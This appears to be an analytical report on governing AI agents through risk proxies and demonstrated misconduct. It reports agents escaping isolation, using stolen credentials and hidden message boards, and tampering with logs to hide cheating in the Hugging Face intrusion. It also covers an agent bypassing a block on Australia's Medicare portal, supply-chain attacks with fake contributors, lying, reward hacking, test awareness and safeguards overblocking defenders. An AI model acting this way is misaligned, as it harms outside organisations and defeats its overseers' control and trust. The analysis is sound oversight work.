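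The size of the jump also depends on the kind of test. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on separate challenges involving real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. A long attack can make gradual improvement look sudden because one failed stage can ruin it. A model that gets through each stage 70% of the time completes a ten-stage attack in about 3% of attempts. At 97% per stage, it completes about 74%. A threshold based on one long test may therefore give little warning before a model crosses it.

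Tests also become less useful as models improve. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the public ExploitBench test, so that test cannot show whether a later model is stronger.

### One model, two levels of access

A developer can also restrict a dangerous ability without withholding the whole model. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply to use it for beneficial work in those fields.

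Fable's classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, block most biology research and high-risk cyber tasks such as penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An older model answers the blocked requests instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Business customers can use Mythos without going through the cyber verification programme if they use it inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, so the product's limits partly replace a check on the customer.

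Withholding the model from everyone would have meant losing its security benefits. About 150 organisations received an early version of Mythos from April 2026, and its users reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. Tiered access keeps some of that benefit, but it depends on classifiers that attackers can study. In February 2026, AISI described an automated way to generate prompts that bypass the safeguards of the best-defended systems.

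### Permissions and tool access

An agent's permissions are more directly linked to harm than compute or capability. An agent with no means of sending payments cannot send a fraudulent one, however capable it is. An operator can remove a permission or require approval for its use. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends granting access for a single task and withdrawing it automatically afterwards. It also proposes giving agents more autonomy as they prove trustworthy, so an agent's record could reduce restraints as well as increase them.

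Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a security framework from the software company Databricks that lists three conditions for an attack: the agent has privileged access, it reads material from untrusted sources, and it can send data out. Suppose an agent reads incoming email, has access to salary records and can post on the web. An attacker could email it hidden instructions to publish the salaries. If the operator removes the agent's ability to post or send anything outside the company, those instructions can no longer make it publish them.

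A list of an agent's permissions can mislead if it doesn't match what the agent can actually reach. In Zero Energy, AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network. But Help Net Security reported that a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services directly. A risk assessment based on the intended permissions would have underestimated the risk.

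Access can also build up unnoticed. One team may give an agent access to customer records, and another may later let it send email, without either team deciding that it should be able to email those records to strangers. Kurtz and Krawiecka therefore propose that operators monitor each agent's total access across all systems.

### Run length and volume

An operator may pause an agent's run, ask a person to review it or limit an account based on usage patterns, such as how long the agent runs, how many requests it makes and how far its behaviour departs from normal. The idea is that unusual or prolonged activity gives an agent more opportunity to go wrong, or shows that it already has.

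According to OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, agents were more likely to use an unauthorised message board the more step-by-step reasoning OpenAI allowed them. They were also more likely to discuss difficult tasks there. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

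These figures do not show that an agent becomes more dangerous the longer it runs. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance per hour of breaking a rule. Its chance of doing so at least once is about 10% over 10 hours and about 33% over 40 hours. Splitting the 40-hour run into four 10-hour runs would not change the total risk.

Task difficulty could also explain the link between long runs and misconduct. An agent that cannot solve its task will tend to keep working and may also be more likely to cheat. If so, repairing or removing impossible tasks would prevent more misconduct than stopping long runs. Difficulty less easily explains the effect of reasoning effort, because OpenAI set the effort level, but more effort may have given agents more time to find the board.

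The same correlations may not hold elsewhere. The agents influenced one another through the board, so the hundreds of runs are not independent observations. The tests also contained an unusual number of tasks that may have been impossible. In an office, a long run may mean only that someone asked an agent to update a large program. And the agents could use a message board only because they shared a place to write messages.

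Zero Energy shows how a limit on run length could become outdated. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break in, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. A 24-hour limit would have stopped at least half of the older model's successful attacks but allowed at least half of the newer model's.

High volume can be a better sign of harm when the suspected harm requires it. Anthropic built Fable 5, an earlier version released in June 2026, to detect people harvesting large numbers of answers to train a competing model. Users it flagged got answers from an older model instead. Anthropic also made Fable less useful to people who appeared to be building a rival frontier model, without telling them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Users flagged by mistake cannot appeal a limit they do not know about.

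### Composite and baseline-drift scores

No single feature predicts harm well, so some researchers combine several into a score. Kurtz and Krawiecka propose scoring each of an agent's access requests on four things: how sensitive the data is, how hard the action would be to undo, how far the request departs from the agent's usual behaviour, and how well it fits the assigned task. The operator sets the weight of each.

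Kurtz and Krawiecka do not give an exact formula, but a simple average illustrates the idea. Suppose an agent wants to email financial forecasts to an outside address late at night. On a scale from 0 to 1, the data might score 0.8, the difficulty of undoing the action 0.9, the departure from normal 0.6 and the mismatch with the task 0.1, for an average of 0.6. An email about the canteen menu might score 0.9 for being hard to undo and 0 for everything else, for an average of about 0.23.

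A high score would prompt a separate AI model to compare the request with the written task, rather than automatically stop the agent. If they matched, the operator could allow the email and review it later; otherwise, the system would block it or ask a person. The checking model must not share the agent's working context, because a malicious instruction there could fool both models.

An average can be moderate even when one value is extreme, so deleting a company's only copy of its accounts could get a moderate score if the agent did it at the usual time and the instructions appeared to allow it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe their dimensions and weights as provisional, and nobody has yet measured how well the combined system separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

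Baseline-drift scores concentrate on changes in behaviour. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe RiskGate, a system that compares an agent's recent actions with its normal ones. It uses a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(k) × log₂[p(k) / q(k)]

Here q(k) is the share of the agent's actions that are normally of type k, and p(k) is the share in a recent period. The score sums over all types of action. It is zero if the shares haven't changed and grows as they diverge. Suppose a banking agent normally spends 70% of its actions checking balances, 20% making transfers and 10% managing accounts. If the shares change to 50%, 40% and 10%, the score is about 0.16 bits, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.085 bits in one of Marín and Chaudhary's examples.

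RiskGate sets the threshold by simulating 5,000 periods of normal agent behavior and finding a score that those periods rarely exceed. It monitors tool calls and transaction outcomes separately, and aims for at most a 1% chance that either raises a false alarm in a given check. Even at that rate, 100 independent checks of an agent that never changed could produce about one false alarm. RiskGate can tighten an agent's limits automatically but cannot loosen them, so an agent restricted by mistake stays restricted until a person intervenes.

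Marín and Chaudhary also work through a fraud that the drift score misses. An attacker uses an agent to attempt five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just below the $5,000 at which a second approval is required. After four transfers have gone through, totaling $19,200, the drift score has reached only about 2% of the alarm threshold, because transfers are a normal part of the agent's work. RiskGate blocks the fifth only because a separate rule flags repeated payments to one destination.

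These calculations show how the system should work under assumed conditions, but Marín and Chaudhary have not measured its detection rate or false-positive rate on real or simulated activity. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, and that the score ignores features such as the recipient and amount of a transfer. They also say they would rather have some false alarms than miss real dangers, but their method for adjusting thresholds penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a miss.

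### Traits of the account or user

A developer can decide how much access to give a customer using information such as the customer's location, employer, identity documents or how they created the account. A request from a hospital laboratory with a known address can deserve a different response from the same request sent by an anonymous account.

In 2026 Anthropic cut off several users whose work looked close to bioweapons research, according to the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One had used an automatically generated account and American computing infrastructure to reach Claude from a region where Anthropic does not offer it. Another case involved help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study traits such as how easily it spreads. The users had tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic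 could not establish whether they meant harm, and such research can have legitimate purposes.

The decision was based partly on conduct, since the users got around Anthropic's regional limits and concealed what they were doing. That is a stronger basis than location or profession alone. Some of the requests came through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with links to military institutions. Cutting off everyone on that platform would have restricted people for belonging to a group, which is the kind of reasoning Marshall warned about in his example of a curfew on the unemployed.

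Personal traits can also justify giving someone more freedom. An identity check can let a hospital researcher use tools that Anthropic blocks for the public. But it burdens people who have good reasons to protect their privacy, and it will not stop an attacker who has stolen a verified user's account.

### Security workers blocked by mistake

Security work shows clearly how proxies can fail, because defenders and attackers study the same flaws and use similar language. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 real requests from an American student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, but the AI system refused 12.2% of them. For two essential tasks, it refused more often: 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to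 attack.

Requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as requests without them, even when the user explained that they were defending the system. Requests for help analysing activity logs, which rarely use such terms, were never refused. The sample shows that refusals placed a heavy burden on people doing authorised work, but it contained no attackers, so it cannot show how many harmful requests the same behaviour would have stopped.

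The problem has also occurred during a real attack. *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (72news.ru, October 2026), summarising an Axios report, described a breach at the open platform OpenCode. Hackers stole its keys to AI services and attacked its systems continuously for two days. Leading AI models helped the team investigate at first, but their safeguards blocked requests when the team tried to upload suspicious code. OpenCode had to get access to a less restricted OpenAI programme to continue.

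A month later, an engineer complained in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic's coding agent had helped fix one flaw in a product he controlled, but its safeguards had then stopped the work. He could apply for an exemption from the safeguards, but approval was not guaranteed, and applying meant waiting several working days, providing an identity document and giving up any exemption from Anthropic's data storage. He finished the work with an open-weight model instead, according to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026).

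According to KIberblick, Anthropic's policy expressly permits people to test systems they own, and a block does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules. The engineer therefore had no finding of misconduct to contest. His remedy was to ask the company that had blocked him to trust him more in future, and a decision several days later would have been little use during an attack like the one on OpenCode.

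Developers can reduce these errors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards in its June release would catch some harmless requests, although they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security reported that the later Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic said its protection was just as strong. If that is right and both versions received similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks were unnecessary.

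### Whether proxies penalise heavy use

Critics can object that risk proxies penalize heavy use of AI. For example, suppose one harmless run in 1,000 triggers a warning, and a developer suspends any account that receives three warnings in a month. A customer with 10,000 harmless runs that month will receive about 10 false warnings and almost certainly lose access, while a customer with 100 will probably receive none. Counting warnings as a share of runs would remove most of this unfairness, although heavy users create more total risk if every run carries the same chance of harm.

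The objection mostly doesn't apply to permissions, because they can limit the damage even if nobody can predict which agent will cause it. An agent that can spend at most $500 a day can lose no more than $3,500 in a week, whether its chance of going wrong is one in 10 or one in 10,000. A drift score protects nobody if it flags the wrong agent. The same spending limit can also apply to a new customer and a heavy user without labeling either as dangerous.

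The limit has to cover all of a company's agents together, because 100 agents that can each lose $500 a day could lose $50,000. A spending limit also cannot contain harms such as the leak of a medical file, which cannot be made secret again. But it is easy to dispute. An operator who needs to buy a $2,000 part can see which limit blocks the purchase and ask for a one-time exception, without having to prove that the agent is safe in general.

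## Restraining AI agents on demonstrated conduct

Once an agent has done something wrong, the people responsible for it no longer have to rely on a risk proxy alone. They can look for the fault that caused the act and restrict the agent accordingly. How strict the restrictions should be depends on how serious the conduct was and how much of it they can prove.

### What an investigator has to show

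An investigator needs to establish which agent acted, what it did, what boundary applied and whether anyone had authorised it to cross that boundary.

Activity logs are the main evidence of what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep them, along with system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. An incident can come from the system itself, from its surroundings (such as malicious instructions planted in a document) or from an error such as misunderstanding a request. A log of only the final action is not enough to tell these causes apart. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the operator has to see what the agent read beforehand to know whether an attacker tricked it.

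Attribution can require records from more than one company. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI then had to determine which of two models was responsible for which actions. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did less, though one ran code on a Hugging Face server and another read ten protected rows of a dataset.

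It can be harder to establish what an agent was allowed to do than what it did. In one 2026 test, AISI asked agents to break into a simulated network and gave them live internet access to download tools. The instructions listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but nobody told them explicitly how they could use the internet. Some agents then took action against real people and organisations, and OpenAI notes that AISI regards the lack of explicit instructions on internet use as a possible cause.

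Whether a model was authorised to act can change what we can infer from its actions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real organisations' live systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test systems connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation. Because the models had permission to attack what they had reason to think were practice targets, the incidents are better evidence of a badly configured test than of a tendency to ignore limits. However, the permission did not extend to the three organisations' systems, since a tester can authorise attacks only on systems it controls.

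### Grades of conduct

Completed harm is the strongest ground for stopping an agent at once, because it shows that the agent could do the damage and did so under real conditions. Investigators must show that the agent's action caused the harm. The size of the harm is a less reliable guide to the agent's tendencies, since it depends partly on luck. An agent that deletes a folder may destroy a company's only records or a copy nobody needed.

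A failed attempt can reveal almost as much about a model as a successful one, because success often depends on whether someone else is vigilant. In AISI's test with live internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It declared a security incident and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. In one run described by the software developer Simon Willison, an agent submitted a code change containing hidden instructions for other AI systems, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it.

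Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the classifiers meant to prevent misuse. This criticism is fair, and it makes the result weaker evidence about how the same models behave with their usual safeguards. But AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated network, so the runs still show that some agents will go beyond what they are authorised to attack without those safeguards.

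An agent can also cross a boundary without trying to hurt anyone. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI calls it cheating when an agent takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve its goal. Cheating can be as minor as looking up an answer. A single case proves that the agent did not obey one limit in one situation, which might justify closer monitoring or removing a tool but would rarely justify withdrawing a model.

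A false report about an act can be more serious than the act itself, because it makes the next violation harder to find. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that the agent in AISI's test wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to urge a developer to accept it, and then told people that the code was an innocent mistake. Investigators have to distinguish lies from errors, since an agent that misreads a test result may sincerely report that its program works. An agent's written reasoning can help them do this. OpenAI found that the agents that tampered with their logs in the Hugging Face evaluations were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors finally saw.

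Misbehaviour is easiest to document in a staged test, because the tester sets the limits on the model's behaviour, knows which model is running and keeps the logs. It is harder to know whether the model would do the same in real use, where the situations that prompt misbehaviour may be rarer and the safeguards stronger.

Real incidents would be better evidence, but few are publicly documented. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (safety reports on its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases. The difference between the two companies may just reflect how much each publishes, so a regulator who counted public incidents would penalise companies for being open.

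### How often models misbehave in tests

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI ran the tests before the model's public release, in a simulation that could not affect live systems, and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

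These attacks took several steps. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that when the testers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, it proposed attacking targets outside the scope of the test. Astra wrote malicious code for another party's software and invented contributors to submit it. These contributors first offered harmless changes, then posted comments supporting one another until a reviewer accepted the code. An agent could hardly do all this by misreading one instruction, so a completed attack is much better evidence of a dangerous tendency than a single stray request.

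The evidence on authorisation is less clear. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator who gave an employee that answer would have trouble claiming later to have refused permission. AISI also ran a version whose instructions limited the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Those runs are stronger evidence that Astra would cross a stated limit, but the headline figure of 29.2% does not measure how often it did so under the clearer instructions.

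OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. In its simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks (34 in all) and Sol about one per 740 (73 in all). Astra's flagged actions included using a service's credential to read Slack messages and changing a script to get past a safeguard. Gooding points out that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, despite having fewer flags overall.

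Both rankings could be right, because an agent doing routine programming seldom gains anything by attacking a stranger, while an agent stuck on a hacking task with its safeguards off may gain a lot. A company that wants Astra to maintain its website should give more weight to OpenAI's figures, and a laboratory planning cybersecurity tests to AISI's. Neither result supports a general claim that one model is better behaved.

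Less serious violations are more common. In July, AISI found that all five models in its cybersecurity tests sometimes cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's rate is plus or minus about three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 and Sol cheated at nearly the same rate, yet only Sol completed any supply-chain attacks, so rates of minor cheating may be a poor guide to which model will do something worse.

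In December, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for many more models. It measured reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

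Even the lowest rate might be too high. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If an office's agents had 100 such chances a day, they would cheat about four times in a five-day week at a rate of 0.8%, and about 314 times at 62.8%. But the scenarios may offer more temptation than an office does. Gray Swan also holds that cheating on small tasks points to trouble on important ones, a hypothesis these figures do not test.

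Cheating rates vary by test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least on its CheatBench test, at 11%, and that the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. On Gray Swan's test, four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5. Instructions can matter too. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. A rule that banned every model with a cheating rate above 10% would ban Opus 5.5 if it used CheatBench, but not if it used Gray Swan's test. Such a rule would therefore have to specify both the test and the instructions.

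### When a model suspects a test

A test is meant to show how a model would behave in real use, but it fails to do so if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Suppose a model recognises a test in 80% of runs, and breaks a rule in 1% of those runs but in 10% of the runs it mistakes for real use. The test will measure a rate of 2.8%, when the rate in real use would be 10%. Running the same test thousands more times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

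Suspecting a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack them because nobody can get hurt, as the Claude models may have done in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its supply-chain results, and this awareness could have raised or lowered the 29.2% figure. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

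Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and, separately, whether the models could tell evaluation from real deployment. A low rate of sabotage is better evidence of how a model will behave in deployment if the model cannot tell the difference.

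That check is less useful if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this may explain Astra's good results in OpenAI's tests. As evidence, it cites Astra's ability to solve maths problems that would take up to about 30 minutes, with 50% accuracy, without writing out any reasoning. The nearest competitor managed problems only about an eighth as long. This shows that Astra can do a lot of unwritten reasoning, but not that it has detected tests this way. OpenAI accepts that Astra could evade its monitors, but says the evidence comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to do so.

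Misbehaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour in one respect. A violation shows that the model will break a particular rule in at least one set of circumstances, and the developer can vary those circumstances to find the cause. A clean result may mean that the model is safe, that it recognised the test, or that the testers never thought of the situation in which it would misbehave. AISI found past incidents useful for designing tests, but called discovering entirely new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

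### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, which it had planned for October 2026. The model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users clearly what work it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could be risky.

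The improvement and the failures may be related. Jain described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and persisting when a task gets hard, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. A model that rarely gives up will try more approaches, and some of them may be forbidden. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion had also been trained to be highly persistent.

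OpenAI has not published rates showing how much worse GPT-6.1 was than its predecessor. But it could justify the cancellation on fairly modest evidence, because no customer yet depended on the model and the older GPT-6 Astra was still available. OpenAI also hopes to build later models on the same base, so it can keep much of the work. Withdrawing a widely used model for the same faults would have disrupted its customers far more.

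### The Hugging Face timeline

The Hugging Face intrusion arose from OpenAI's training runs and internal evaluations, not a public deployment. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, partly because the company wanted to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report describes what the agents did and what the staff knew at each stage.

The earliest warnings came during ordinary tasks. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get around the internet restriction and failed. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in a shared software store asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own.

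By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team had noticed this and some of the messages. On the same day, agents in unrelated research created a repository on Hugging Face using its users' login tokens, which were already exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July breach, but agents were already using other people's credentials on an outside company's platform in May.

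On 26 June, agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator control of the shared store. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents continued until their activity overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they blocked the weaknesses they had found and brought a rebuilt store online. The incident response leaders still did not understand the significance of the messages between agents, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

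Agents got past their isolation again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its systems, and on 20 July it connected that activity to Hugging Face's breach. It then stopped the active runs of the evaluation. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model.

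### When each rule would have intervened

A rule that allowed restrictions only after harm to outsiders would have applied from 11 July, when the breach began. But OpenAI did not learn of that harm until 20 July, a week after the breach had ended, so the rule could have prevented further damage by the agents but none of the damage to Hugging Face.

The store's failure on 4 July was also a harm, although the victim was OpenAI. A rule that counted it as a harm would have allowed staff to intervene six days before the breach. They did intervene, but they mainly restricted the store rather than the agents. Some of the agents that returned ran on a model OpenAI had trained while the message board was open. Within a day or so of the restart, they had found a new way to leave messages. Replacing the store fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, but not their tendency to look for others.

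A rule based on precursor conduct could have prompted intervention much earlier. The failed attempt on 8 May would have triggered it if anyone had been watching for such attempts. By 26 May, 46 days before the breach, staff had seen agents break the internet restriction. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach. At that point responders knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using the store in unapproved ways. An interim pause would have given them time to find the administrator access, which they did not yet know about.

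In AISI's July tests, between 8% and 14% of runs involved cheating. At that rate, an evaluation with 100 runs will almost certainly include at least one violation, so a developer that stopped every evaluation at the first sign of misconduct would finish very few. A rule for stopping evaluations would need to exclude minor shortcuts and apply to more serious signs, such as agents contacting outside systems or co-ordinating without permission.

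OpenAI's later review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. This supports grading violations by severity, because the overall rate alone would not have shown the increase.

Better detection would not have been enough unless someone was prepared to act on it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert on 27 June came much earlier than that, and staff decided to let the run continue.

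A proxy rule would have applied before the first evaluation began, because the research model was highly capable and the evaluation asked it to hack with its safeguards off. Either fact could have justified strict isolation. OpenAI had already acted on this kind of proxy by denying the agents direct internet access, but the agents got around this restriction. A stricter rule that also cut off shared services would probably have prevented the breach, though it would also have interfered with other, harmless research that needed those services to install software.

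The choice of proxy would also have mattered. A rule covering only hacking evaluations would have missed the training runs in May, in which agents filled in spreadsheets and looked for scientific data. Covering every use of the most capable models would have caught more of the early misconduct but burdened far more work. A limit on reasoning effort might have reduced use of the message board without anyone learning that the board existed.

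### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach happened while OpenAI was overlooking these warnings, but the agent involved had not been asked to hack anything. On 18 June 2026 it was researching public spending on medicines and visited a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked its access to certain information, and the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It gained access to public and non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, and that OpenAI said the work was part of an internal evaluation.

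The direct harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public. A rule that ranked incidents only by damage would have placed this incident near the bottom.

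The case is much stronger as an example of a crossed boundary. OpenAI identified the agent as its own. The portal's refusals marked the limit, whatever the agent's instructions had said. Marles said that nobody had asked the agent to go further, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI had no power to authorise access to the government's private files anyway. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". His comparison fits how computer crime laws commonly work, since unauthorised access can be an offence even if the intruder damages nothing.

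Australian officials also examined OpenAI's activity on three other government-related websites. Marles said it appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. A rule based on conduct would therefore have restricted the agent at the Medicare portal and left the other activity alone, while a rule based on whether an agent was visiting government websites would have treated all four cases alike.

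But a rule based on conduct can work only after someone who can apply it learns what happened. The government's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August, during the review it began after the Hugging Face intrusion, but did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It sent the notice to a department's generic email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was then voluntary.

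Even after the email arrived, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. By the time Albanese made the breach public two days later, the government had closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

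## How strong the evidence must be for each restraint

A developer that learns of a breach like the one at the Medicare portal could pause the agent for an hour or withdraw the model from every customer. The pause can be justified by weaker evidence because a mistaken pause does less damage than a mistaken withdrawal. A simple calculation shows how much weaker the evidence can be.

### The basic rule

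Let p be the chance that an agent's session will do harm, H the size of that harm in money, e the share of it that a restraint would prevent, and C the cost of the restraint. Restraining the session prevents p × H × e of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if

p × H × e > C, which is the same as p > C / (e × H).

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives an equivalent rule for regulators, who should prohibit an activity if the chance that it is harmful, times the gain from stopping it, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, times the loss from stopping it. *CASEL* (2026), a proposal for deciding when agents may act without a check, applies similar reasoning to single actions. It lets e vary with the tool the agent uses and how easily someone could reverse the action.

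A developer has to measure e, because intervening can make things worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent was going to fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or sent the agent a warning. The predictor scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet on one set of questions the interventions cut an agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, because they made many runs fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

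Vasudev and colleagues calculate that intervening helps only if the failure rate exceeds d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so intervening helped a little. These interventions tried to correct an agent in the middle of a task, and stopping it altogether would have different effects. But Vasudev and colleagues also suggest a trial on about 50 tasks before wider use, and that would suit other restraints too.

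### A worked example

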